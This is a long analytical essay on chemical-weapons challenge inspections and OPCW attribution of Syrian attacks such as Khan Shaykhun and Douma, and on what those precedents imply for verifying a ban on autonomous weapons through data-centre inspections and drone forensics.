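Sudan looks like an obvious case for a challenge inspection. Sputnik, citing The Washington Post, reported in November 2026 that the Sudanese authorities had allegedly built up a secret stock of chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up a list of targets. Governments created challenge inspections to find such hidden stockpiles. Instead, some members asked Sudan for an explanation, and the OPCW offered technical help. Sudan had said in July that it was ready to cooperate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's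 *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). In March the UK government had called on Sudan to release the findings of its own inquiry, in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Sudan could not have voted on a request against itself, although it has a seat on the Council until May 2027, when other African states take over, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

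One explanation for the members' reluctance is fear of retaliation. Tucker mentions the risk that the accused country would respond with a challenge of its own. That risk would worry a country with many secret military sites, but it is less clear why it would have stopped all the smaller members, unless they feared another kind of pressure.

Governments also worry about exposing their intelligence. Under the treaty, an accuser needs only a "concern" and does not have to meet a standard of evidence or reveal its sources, but inspectors need precise information to find the right building. The request itself can cite press reports instead of secret intelligence. In Sudan's case, a newspaper had already described videos, documents and text messages, so the need to protect sources cannot explain much of governments' reluctance to request an inspection there.

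A more serious risk is that inspectors find nothing. In Völkerrechtsblog's *No chemical or any other weapons of mass destruction were developed* (2022), Florian Jurina, a law student, points out that the accused could then present itself as "washed clean", whatever the truth. Inspectors who go in after five days and stay for three and a half may well find nothing. In the workshop's scenario, they detected no listed warfare chemicals, and the host demanded compensation for lost profits and bad publicity.

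Members have also had easier options. Under Article IX, one state can ask another for an explanation and should get an answer within ten days. Britain tried this after the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. According to Jurina, Russia sent back a list of its own questions and didn't answer Britain's. More often, governments have asked the OPCW for help on their own territory. Its 2025 update lists improvised missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, as well as Syria.

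These missions probably explain most of the disuse. When someone uses a poison, the blood and soil samples and the witnesses are normally found where the victims are, so investigators can learn a lot without entering the accused country. An AI inquiry could not rely on this to the same extent. In the earlier example, investigators would find wreckage and survivors in the market town, but the evidence of how the attacker chose the target might all be across the border.

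The improvised routes also have drawbacks. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, warn that ad hoc methods are more open to criticism, especially in times of political tension. They can also need more votes than a challenge inspection. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reports that Ukraine asked the Executive Council for an investigation. The proposal might need majority support, according to a Reuters report in CBW Magazine (2025). A challenge inspection would go ahead at Ukraine's request unless enough members voted to stop it. But Jurina predicted in 2022 that Russia would probably reject or ignore a request to inspect its territory.

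*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that a US-led coalition should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites in April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma. It also questions the choice of one of the targets, a doubt that inspectors might have been able to settle before the strikes.

Defenders of the power reply that it can deter violations even if nobody uses it. John Bolton, then a US Under Secretary of State, called challenge inspections "a deterrent to would-be violators" in January 2002. The argument has some merit, because a government that plans a secret weapons plant has to prepare a cover story and find workers it can trust in case inspectors visit, and nobody can count the plants that governments decided not to build. But deterrence depends on the expectation that somebody will eventually request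 an inspection. In 2002, when the treaty was five years old, some officials and analysts were already worried that the power would lose its credibility if it stayed unused. If the reports about Sudan are true, the threat of inspection did not deter its army.

Some members have also neglected practical preparations. At the end of May 2025, 51 of them had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their countries, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The OPCW was still looking for states that would provide aircraft at short notice.

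### Three AI sites

Suppose the two countries in the border-town example had joined a treaty that bans autonomous weapons and copies the CWC's rules on challenge inspections. After the attack on the market, the town's national government could request inspections of the data centre that the neighbour's army uses, its drone unit's base, and the command post that ordered the flight.

Inspectors would face the transparency-security tradeoff everywhere: a state believes that the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less secure. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this tradeoff and also lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" as a challenge. An authentic record of a drone choosing its own target would prove a breach, but inspectors could not conclude from records of soldiers choosing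 targets, however many, that no drone ever did, because the host might have left out the record that mattered.

At the data centre, the inspectors would ask which programs ran before and during the attack, who started them, and whether anyone had since changed the targeting software. The host would want to shield its intelligence agencies' work, other customers' data and the AI models. Under the CWC's rules, the host could cover the machines and log them off. Those measures protect trade secrets in a chemical plant while still letting inspectors look at tanks and pipes, but in a data centre they would leave only the outside of the cabinets to inspect. The rules protect only information unrelated to the accusation, but nobody can tell whether a file is related without opening it.

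Watching the exits would do very little to preserve evidence of prohibited AI use. CWC inspectors monitor exits to stop anyone removing drums of nerve agent, but they may not search people or private cars as they leave. Tucker's workshop noted that people could take incriminating documents out in those cars. Someone could carry AI files out on a pocket-sized storage drive or send them over a network. An administrator could delete the files within minutes of hearing about the request, or make them unreadable by destroying the key to an encrypted disk. The army could also replace the targeting software with a version that waits for human approval.

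Inspectors might get further with narrow questions. The OPCW uses a similar technique, called blinding, for chemical samples. At its strictest setting, the software shows only whether a sample contains one of the most tightly controlled chemicals. At a data centre, inspectors could ask whether a particular program ran between four and six in the morning and receive only a yes or a no. The workshop objected to strict blinding because an analyst who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the machine is working properly, and that objection applies to data centres too.

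Harack and colleagues propose dealing with that problem by using a data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could test a claim without revealing the secrets behind it. States would also have to install special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Even then, the hardware could provide evidence only about computing done after it was installed.

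At the drone unit, the inspectors would want to see the drones and their control stations, the flight records, the names of the pilots on duty and the receipts for explosives. They could also pick several drones from the store and test whether they attack without a pilot's command. Random choice would be reasonable here, because the workshop thought it worked best for places that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. The host would want to hide the drones' radio frequencies, sensor range and resistance to jamming, because these details would help an enemy bring the drones down. A single inspector from a third country could watch the test and report only whether the drones attacked by themselves.

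But before the inspectors arrived, the unit could load different software or put remotely operated drones of the same make on the shelves. It could also leave, since a small drone unit, unlike a chemical plant, may fit into a few vans. Even a test without such tampering would not show what mode the drones were in over the market. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of effort.

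At a command post, the inspectors would ask for the order to attack, the messages about it and the record of who approved the target. If the officers had relied on a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for humans to approve, the inspectors would also want to see what it had displayed and question the people who were on duty. The host would have good reasons to hide almost everything else in the building, including plans for the next operation, the names of informants and intelligence from allies. The two sides might agree to limit the search to messages about one attack over a few hours, with unrelated lines blacked out, but the host would then decide which lines were unrelated.

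In five days, the staff could fabricate an approval and backdate it to the morning of the attack. The officers could agree on a story or go on leave. The workshop's invented country similarly told every worker except the manager to stay at home, saying this would give the inspectors better access.

### What would still be there after five days

A factory that has made nerve agent in quantity is hard to clean completely in five days. A deleted file may leave nothing.

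Evidence is least likely to survive when the accused holds the only copy. Examples include the flight log on a control station, the settings of a targeting program and the software on the unit's remaining drones. Routine overwriting might erase some of this evidence, so a gap in the records would prove little unless the treaty had required the army to keep them.

Evidence held by others is much more likely to survive. The neighbour cannot wipe the wreckage in the market, and the drone's manufacturer may know which software it delivered. If the army used a foreign company's AI model, that company may hold provider logs, which record accounts, requests and outputs. Some evidence at the sites would also be hard to remove. If the drones have an autonomous mode, there are probably manuals, training courses and purchase orders for it, and dozens of people who have seen them. A false approval is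 easy to write but harder to insert into backups and the files of a higher headquarters. These sources could show that the army had autonomous drones and knew how to use them. To establish how the drone was used in the market attack, the inspectors would still need a surviving flight record or a witness from the unit.

A treaty could shorten the delay by requiring states to declare their large data centres in advance. Under the CWC's deadlines for declared plants, inspectors would then be inside within 39 hours, though armies would be unlikely to agree to declare their command posts. Even 39 hours is long enough to delete a file, so the duty to preserve records would have to begin before the host learned of the request. Sealing records at the time of the attack would achieve this. Inspectors would have little reason to trust a promise to stop deleting once the notice arrived. The CWC already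 makes the host record departing vehicles before the inspectors reach the site, and according to Tucker, the OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility".

The inspectors would also need the skills to recognise tampering. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, and it kept digital cameras off its list of approved equipment because the pictures were too easy to manipulate. Its more recent work with phone metadata in Ukraine is very different from examining a military server. A specialist might notice that somebody had installed new software on every drone the day before the visit. The CWC's rules require the inspectors' report to assess how far the host cooperated, so the report should include such a discovery. The discovery would justify suspicion, but it would not show that a machine had chosen the market.

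## How do investigators establish who was responsible?

A laboratory can show that people in a town breathed sarin without showing who released it. To name the attacker, investigators also have to know which forces were within range, what aircraft those forces flew and who commanded them, so the investigation needs military analysts and pilots as well as chemists. It also needs governments to tolerate a finding of who was responsible. The mandate of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission in Syria did not include attributing responsibility (OPCW, 2017), which made the mission easier for the Syrian government and its ally Russia to accept. It also meant that any investigation of who was responsible would start late, with evidence that other people had chosen.

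### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

On 7 August 2015 the UN Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously for Resolution 2235. It set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) of the UN and the OPCW to identify those involved in chemical attacks in Syria "to the greatest extent feasible". The JIM could take up an incident only if the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission had already found that it involved, or probably involved, the use of a chemical as a weapon.

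A three-person panel led the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. Virginia Gamba of Argentina headed the first panel, which decided by consensus, and Edmond Mulet of Guatemala headed the second. Their investigators could not force anyone to testify or hand over documents. The mechanism's *Third report* (2016) describes the material they gathered, including transcripts of more than 200 interviews, more than 450 videos and 8,500 pages of documents. They also asked 28 governments for information. Forensic institutes found that some videos showed a different place or day than claimed, or an ordinary explosion, and at some sites somebody appeared to have brought in bomb fragments from elsewhere.

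The panel graded its evidence as "overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient". It needed only sufficient evidence to name a party, meaning evidence credible and reliable enough to support a finding that the party was involved. A criminal court would apply a much higher standard of proof.

In most of the cases, investigators could not identify the attacker from the chemical, because every side in the war had access to chlorine. They looked instead at how the gas had arrived. In Sarmin on 16 March 2015, a device fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and killed the family of six inside. The damage fitted a heavy object dropped from high altitude, and witnesses reported a helicopter. Rebels had captured 15 helicopters, nine of them in working order, when they took the Taftanaz airbase, but the JIM found no evidence that rebels had flown any helicopter at the times and places in question.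 Helicopters need trained mechanics and spare parts, and the government's air defences would very probably have detected or destroyed one in rebel hands. This left the government as the only likely operator of the helicopter.

The JIM named a responsible party in six cases:

| Place and date | Chemical | Party named | What singled that party out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces | A helicopter dropped the device |
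| Sarmin, 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces | A helicopter dropped the device |
| Qmenas, 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces | A helicopter dropped the device |
| Marea, 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | The shells came from its territory |
| Umm Hawsh, 15–16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | The mortar shells had a range of 1–2 km and came from its side |
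| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government | An aerial bomb, and impurities in the sarin |

*Chemical and biological security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the chemical used at Talmenes and Qmenas as chlorine, but the JIM's conclusions on those two attacks referred only to a "toxic substance".

In five other cases the panel named nobody. One was an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 18 April 2014. The government admitted to an air strike there at the time and said that a green gas had escaped from a house hit in the strike. But somebody had moved the remains of the munition, and according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016), the panel could not tell whether the bomb had contained a chemical or had struck chemicals on the ground. The panel was right to leave the case open, because an air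 strike at the right place and time does not prove that the bomb carried a chemical.

Flight records might have settled some of these cases. The Syrian government told the JIM that it had no flight plans for the operations in question. Its comments to the Security Council on the third report, *Letter dated 10 October 2016 from the Permanent Representative* (2016), mentioned that a national committee had reviewed flight plans from two of the airbases concerned. The JIM asked which military units had supplied the plans, and had received no reply when it published its fourth report later that month.

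### Khan Shaykhun

Early on 4 April 2017, sarin spread through Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria held by jihadist and other armed groups. The OPCW Fact-Finding Mission counted about 100 dead. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) considered eight possible explanations and investigated three in depth: an aircraft dropped a sarin bomb, somebody set off a container of sarin on the road to frame the government, or government bombs hit a rebel chemical store. The JIM found nothing to connect either of the buildings suggested as the store with a release of sarin.

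The sarin had come from a crater in a road in the north of the town. The crater was about 1.5 metres wide and half a metre deep, and it did not appear on a satellite image from the day before. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM)'s *Seventh report* (2017) explains why the experts thought a bomb had made it. A metal cabinet three to five metres away had no significant holes or dents, so whatever landed there contained little explosive. Yet something had driven a large piece of metal deep into the ground. A heavy bomb full of liquid, with a small charge to burst it open, would explain both findings. A filler cap in the crater matched Syrian chemical bombs and no others known to the JIM's source.

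The Syrian government argued that somebody had placed a 25-litre container of sarin on the road with up to 10 kg of explosive. The experts replied that a charge of that size would have done far more damage to the surroundings. One institute could not rule out other causes, and the JIM concluded only that an aerial bomb was more likely.

The evidence about aircraft was weaker. The government gave the JIM copies of logbooks from the Shayrat airbase, and the investigators went there to check them. Two entries matched the time of the attack, but they recorded conventional strikes on targets about 8 and 18 km from Khan Shaykhun. One pilot said in an interview that he had come no closer than 7 to 9 km. The other was missing after his plane was shot down. A map from another source put an aircraft about 5 km from the town. A bomb released at high altitude travels a long way forward as it falls, and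 a weapons expert confirmed that one could have reached the town from those distances. The evidence therefore showed only that an aircraft could have carried out the attack. The JIM conceded that it had "no specific information confirming whether or not" a plane from Shayrat had attacked Khan Shaykhun that morning.

The government had also changed its account. In April 2017 it announced that its air force had bombed the town around noon with conventional weapons. Later an air force representative told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

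Witnesses also disagreed with one another. Several had seen or heard aircraft early in the morning, and a member of the local spotter network, who listened to air force radio, remembered a warning about a plane that had taken off from Shayrat. Others had heard no warning. One witness woke to explosions at about seven and said no aircraft had been overhead. Two videos supported the majority, because they captured the sound of an aircraft together with an explosion. Forensic institutes dated the videos to between 6.42 and 6.52.

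### Impurities as a signature

The strongest link to the government came from the chemistry of the sarin. Syria made sarin by mixing isopropanol, a common alcohol, with methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), and added hexamine as a stabiliser. In 2014, when the OPCW removed Syria's declared chemical stockpile for destruction, it kept samples of the DF. The JIM could therefore ask a laboratory to compare five samples from the government's stock with soil and other material from Khan Shaykhun.

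Every manufacturing step leaves by-products, and some survive into the finished chemical. The laboratory found one called PF6 in all five stock samples and in the material from the town. Its tests showed that PF6 formed when DF was made with hydrogen fluoride, but not with another common source of fluorine. PF6 also remained after distillation and did not form during long storage. Hydrogen fluoride is a dangerous gas to handle, so its use suggested a proper chemical plant rather than an improvised workshop.

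PF6 alone could only identify a production method, which another country might also use. But two of the five stock samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When chemists make sarin from DF containing that impurity, two more groups of by-products form, and the laboratories found both in the samples from Khan Shaykhun. The JIM concluded that the DF had very likely come from the Syrian government's stock.

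The panel described the combination as "believed to be unique". This caution was sensible, because nobody had tested every batch of DF in the world. The panel also stated that the result showed where the ingredient came from, not who had released the sarin. Someone could have stolen the ingredient from the government. The panel therefore also needed evidence about the crater and the aircraft to conclude that the government had carried out the attack. On 26 October 2017, it declared itself "confident" of the government's responsibility, based on all this evidence.

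### The objections

Russia and Syria rejected the finding, which the UN Security Council discussed on 7 November with Mulet present. Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. The panel had decided that the risk outweighed the benefit, because a group linked to al-Qaeda controlled the town and somebody had since filled the crater with concrete. That was a fair reason not to visit the town. The investigators had a weaker reason for taking no samples when they visited the Shayrat airbase, which was that they had little chance of finding a trace of one bomb on a site of about 10 square kilometres. A negative result would have meant little, but a positive one would have been very important, and taking a few swabs of the bomb stores and aircraft would have taken little effort.

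Russia also objected to the chain of custody. Unidentified people had collected the metal fragments, and the JIM agreed that this reduced their value as evidence. The problem was smaller for the sarin, because the rebels' samples matched the government's. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, points out that both also matched the OPCW's own samples from victims. These matches could not rule out that someone had planted the filler cap. But photographs showed the cap and the buried metal in the crater between about 8:00 and 9:15 that morning, which would have left a forger little time.

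The suspicion that the attack was staged drew on odd medical records. They gave admission times before the attack for 57 patients, and placed ten patients in a hospital 125 km away at seven o'clock, at most half an hour after the sarin was released. The JIM suggested that records were poorly kept in the chaos, or that someone had tried to exaggerate the disaster for the media, but it did not investigate. It should have, if only because the accused can use an unexplained anomaly to challenge the findings. However, errors in the hospital records would not explain the impurities in the sarin. Anyone staging the attack would have needed a large amount of sarin made from the government's own DF, and a way to make a crater that looked as if a bomb had caused it.

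### The vetoes and the new team

Russia had already begun to block the renewal of the JIM's mandate. On 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun findings came out, it vetoed a one-year extension, arguing that the Council should see the findings first. It vetoed another draft on 16 November and a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension the next day. Russia's own draft, which asked for a new investigation of Khan Shaykhun, received only four votes. The mandate expired that week.

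Britain and other governments then took the matter to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the CWC's members voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia protested that this power belonged to the Security Council. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) started work a year later. It may investigate only attacks that the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed and on which the JIM reached no final conclusion. Ghouta, the deadliest chemical attack of the war, fell outside the mandates of both the JIM and the IIT because a separate UN team, not the Fact-Finding Mission, had investigated it.

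The IIT names a party when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the party was responsible, by which it means a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN commissions of inquiry use the same standard, which is lower than the "clear and convincing evidence" that Sellström's team claimed for the use of sarin in Ghouta. A low threshold is defensible for a body that cannot punish anyone, as long as governments and journalists do not treat its findings as verdicts. The IIT stresses that it is not a court and cannot rule that a state has broken the CWC.

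It has published five reports. The first, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. In the chlorine attack, a helicopter dropped a cylinder through the roof of a hospital, according to the passage quoted in Al-Bab (2020). The second, in April 2021, concerned a chlorine attack on Saraqib in 2018. The Syrian government dismissed that report as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The third covered Douma. The fourth, in February 2024, held Islamic State responsible for a mustard gas attack on Marea in September 2015. The fifth, in January 2026, covered an attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016.

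### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an apartment building in Douma, near Damascus. A yellow gas cylinder lay on its roof terrace and another on a bed in a nearby building. In March 2019 the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

Two former OPCW inspectors disputed the findings. Ian Henderson, an engineer, argued in an internal assessment that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, complained that colleagues had altered a draft report in ways that overstated the evidence for chlorine. In June 2018, Whelan and other OPCW staff had consulted toxicologists in Germany, who ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. The final report's timeline omits this trip, according to *‘Highly Protected’*, a Grayzone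 article reprinted by TRANSCEND Media Service. The Grayzone has championed the dissenters for years.

In February 2020, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, responded that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and that Whelan had left before the mission did most of its analysis. Arias said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. His reply dealt more with their positions in the organisation than with the toxicology.

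The IIT then investigated the case for two years with new experts. In January 2023 it concluded that at least one helicopter of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit, had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people it could name, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. It attributed the speed of the deaths to a very high concentration of gas inside the building. A toxicologist it consulted found the symptoms "overall, consistent" with chlorine. The Grayzone article objects that the IIT did not identify this expert and that the OPCW has never rebutted the earlier opinion.

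The IIT's account of who dropped the cylinders is more convincing than Henderson's assessment and rests on much more work, including new computer simulations of the impacts. But the critics are right about the missing consultation. If the OPCW had recorded the dissent in its 2019 report, as the Secretary-General's Mechanism allows, readers could have compared the toxicologists' view with the rest of the evidence instead of learning about it from leaks. An AI inquiry would probably divide its experts even more, because few of its methods would have been tested in earlier cases.

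### What changed after Assad

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell on 8 December 2024. In February 2025 an IIT member entered Syria for the first time, and the new authorities promised full access. The IIT's fifth report was the first it completed with Syrian cooperation, but the team could rely little on the official records it had long wanted (OPCW, 2026).

The investigators began with a dented chlorine cylinder. A ballistics expert calculated from the damage that it had hit sloping ground at 120 metres per second, almost at a right angle to the slope. A second expert simulated more than 40,000 drops to find which heights and speeds would produce that impact. A helicopter could have dropped the cylinder from above 550 metres at full speed, or from above 800 metres when flying slowly. A plane would have had to fly unusually slowly and below 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had also seen or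 heard a helicopter.

The IIT then considered 13 airbases within range. Rebels held six, and the IIT knew of no rebel group that flew crewed aircraft. It also excluded Aleppo's airport, which was far from the target and near the front line. Satellite images showed suitable helicopters at four of the other six bases. Witnesses, including at least five spotters, pointed to one of these, Hama. The IIT also had a recording, supposedly of the pilot talking to Hama's control tower, but could not authenticate it.

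In September 2025 the new government handed over the flight records from Hama, which contained no matching flight. Experts told the IIT that leaving a chemical mission out of the official records would have fit the old air force's secrecy about such missions, so the gap did not contradict the finding. That is plausible, but it means the records could only have counted against the accused. An investigator may reason this way if the other evidence is strong enough without the records, as it seems to be here. Investigators of AI use should expect the same problem, because an army that hides a forbidden attack will probably also leave it out of its computer logs.

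The IIT also examined whether the attack had been staged. Chlorine strips the zinc out of brass, turning the metal red-brown for a short time before corrosion covers it. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack showed that colour on the valve, which ruled out a cylinder reused from a much earlier attack. The cylinder also sat in a metal frame with three fins. No investigator had seen this design before, but Syrian forces used it repeatedly afterwards, so anyone staging the attack would have had to guess the design in advance.

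The larger discoveries came in May 2026, when inspectors and Syrian teams found chemical weapons that the Assad government had never declared. The National (2026) reports that Syrian teams located more than 70 rockets and bombs, as well as hexamine and ingredients for sarin. The bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and some rockets were the type used in Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. UN Geneva (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council it was a "momentous discovery". By September the authorities had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

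The finds show that the government had lied about giving up its whole arsenal, and that it possessed the kinds of weapon investigators had identified from fragments. This makes it harder to defend the theory that somebody else carried out the attacks, although a bomb in a store does not reveal who dropped a similar one in 2017. Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, reports for the Syrian state news agency that the new government has also given the OPCW about 100,000 documents. These could include orders and names. Investigators will have to authenticate the papers too, because the new rulers fought the old ones and have strong reason to blame them.

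### What followed from naming the culprit

The first consequences were modest. In January 2017, the United States sanctioned 18 Syrian officials after the JIM's findings. A month later, Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions. In April 2021, after the first IIT report, the CWC's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, the first such suspension of any country. In 2023, the members called on governments to stop exports that could help Syria make chemical weapons.

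Findings can deter attacks only if somebody is willing to act on them, and none of this work stopped the attacks in Syria while they were going on. The JIM first blamed the Syrian armed forces in August 2016. According to the IIT, a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on Kafr Zeita less than six weeks later, and the attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun followed the next spring. Douma, in April 2018, is the most recent attack that the IIT has attributed to the government. By then the government was winning the war, and American, British and French forces bombed its chemical sites a week after Douma, so little of the credit for the end of the attacks can go to the reports.

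No international court has tried anyone for these attacks. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad over Ghouta in 2023, but France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he was head of state when they issued it. Evidence from the reports can still be used in later trials, because the IIT has to share its material with a UN body that prepares criminal cases on Syria. That evidence matters more now that Syria has a government willing to prosecute. The National reports that several of the suspects in the chemical weapons programme were major generals under Assad.

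### What could replace the chemical marker in an AI case?

The impurities in the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun were good evidence because very few people could have produced them. The value of a clue depends on how many times more probable it is if the accused is guilty than if somebody else is. The probability of finding sarin with all the impurities of the Syrian stock is high if the accused is guilty and close to zero if somebody else is.

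Suppose investigators recover the software from one of the drones that attacked the market in the border town, and identify the AI model it ran. If 5,000 companies, armies and hobbyists use that model, the discovery leaves 5,000 possible users. If the accused army and its main rival both use it, the ratio between those two is about one, and the discovery doesn't help investigators tell which of them was responsible. An open-weight model is the extreme case because anyone can download it. It resembles the chlorine in Syria, which the JIM found was available to every side.

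An army's own version of a model would be a better clue, especially if the army had trained it further on secret images of its enemy's vehicles. Its files would then differ from everyone else's, much as the government's DF differed from DF made in other ways. Investigators would still need a sample to compare it with. They had one for the sarin only because Syria had joined the CWC and surrendered its declared stock three years before the attack. Few armies would hand over a secret model for comparison, though they might agree to deposit its hash.

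Even a perfect match would prove less than it did at Khan Shaykhun, because someone can copy a model without removing the original, whereas the owner of stolen DF may notice that some is missing. A forger could load the copied model onto a drone and leave the wreckage for inspectors to find. Faking the impurities in the sarin would have required either stolen DF or both a chemical plant and detailed knowledge of the Syrian process. If the model ran on a company's servers, the company's account records, rather than anything in the model, might identify the customer.

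The chlorine cases are a more useful precedent. The JIM and the IIT traced the helicopters because they could not trace the gas. After the attack on the market, investigators would probably learn more from where the drones took off, who controlled that ground and how far the drones could fly than from the name of the model on board.

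## What evidence does an autonomous weapon leave behind?

Finding the launch site in the border-town example would point to the neighbour's army, but the army could admit the attack and still deny that it broke the ban, because it could claim that pilots flew the drones. To test that claim, investigators would have to use wreckage, recordings and the memories of people on the ground to work out whether a pilot guided each drone to what it hit.

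Investigators cannot tell from the outside of the drone whether it was autonomous, because the same aircraft can be autonomous or remotely operated depending on its control software (Altmann, *Verification Is Possible*, 2024). A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, may switch between human approval and AI control depending on the mission, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). Investigators therefore need to find out whether the drone could choose a target by itself, and then whether it did so in this attack. Most of the available evidence concerns only what the drone was able to do.

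Investigators at least have plenty of wreckage to examine. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones and lost many of them, as Kallenborn notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025). His essay, which draws on *Sherlock Drone*, a longer article he wrote with Plichta, proposes that investigators use drone forensics (examining a drone's parts and data) to check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons.

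### Inside the wreckage

A drone that recognises targets in camera images needs a fairly powerful computer. Investigators in Ukraine have repeatedly found the Jetson Orin, a module costing a few hundred dollars that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and computer vision. Kallenborn writes that a chip of this kind is not conclusive evidence of an autonomous weapon, but that its absence would be strong evidence against one.

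The chip shows only that the drone could have run demanding software. That software may have handled navigation, or kept the drone pointed at a vehicle that a pilot had already selected. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Ukraine's public database of parts from Russian weapons lists Nvidia components in reconnaissance drones, which are used for observation.

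The absence of an AI chip may be less decisive than Kallenborn suggests. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, uses simple tracking functions to home in on radar. Russia has begun to fit some of its Geran-2 attack drones with seekers that detect radar stations, according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026). Such a weapon might pick its own target without an AI chip, and so meet the definition that the CCW's expert group adopted in September.

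A camera on a drone is weak evidence of autonomy, because a human pilot needs one too. It is stronger evidence if the drone had no way to transmit the pictures, because then an onboard computer probably used them, though perhaps only to navigate.

The control link is a better clue. If a recovered drone seems unable to receive commands, Kallenborn would treat that as strong evidence that it operated autonomously. Investigators first have to rule out that the antenna burned or broke off, by looking for a receiver and an antenna socket. They also have to look for a spool of optical fibre, because some pilots steer drones through a thin glass cable that unrolls behind the aircraft, so there is no radio signal to detect. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Russia and Ukraine both turned to fibre-optic drones on a large scale after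 running into trouble with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025.

Another innocent explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that somebody entered a building's coordinates before take-off and the drone flew there with no pilot and no software choosing anything. Such a drone needs no link. Even if a drone did have a working link, that does not prove anyone was using it.

Stored software is much better evidence if investigators can read it. A list of object types to attack shows what somebody prepared the drone to recognise. Code that goes from recognition to attack without waiting for a command shows that the drone could act alone. Once a drone has crashed in enemy territory, the attacker can no longer change its software, as it could with a drone still in its own store. The people who pick up the wreck could change it, so the chain of custody has to start when they recover it, with a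 hash of the memory.

Even if investigators can read the code, the army could say that the software only highlighted objects on a pilot's screen, or that the autonomous mode was switched off. Investigators may not be able to read the code at all, because a military drone may have encrypted memory or a self-destruct function.

Flight logs and onboard video come closest to proof of what happened in a particular attack. An authentic log might show that the software recognised a lorry and began a dive without receiving a command. A pilot's command just before the dive would be strong evidence of human control, although the pilot might have approved the target within a second of the software proposing it. A drone that explodes on its target may destroy its own log. *Drone Forensics*, published by the NATO-linked military research centre JAPCC, advises examiners to look at the remote controller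 and the mobile device as well as the drone, but after a cross-border attack those would be on the attacker's side of the border. Altmann would address this by having armies seal a record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon when it happens.

### How the drones behaved

Phones, security cameras and radar can record a drone's flight even if the explosion leaves nothing to examine. Investigators can look for a reaction too fast for a person. Altmann estimates that remote control involves seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of human thought, while an autonomous weapon could react in a fraction of a second.

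Suppose a camera shows a lorry coming round a corner and a drone turning towards it a tenth of a second later. No pilot could have seen the lorry on a screen and responded in that time, so a computer must have made the turn. But a pilot could have chosen the lorry as the target earlier and then handed over to tracking software. A slow reaction would not rule out an autonomous attack, since a programmer can build in a delay.

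The number of drones is another clue. If hundreds attack together, they are unlikely to have a pilot each. Altmann would also look at how many groups were manoeuvring independently, because each group would need its own operators. But hundreds of drones can also fly together without making any decisions, as at a light show, where each follows a route programmed in advance. The clue is nearly worthless in a small attack, because six drones may have six pilots.

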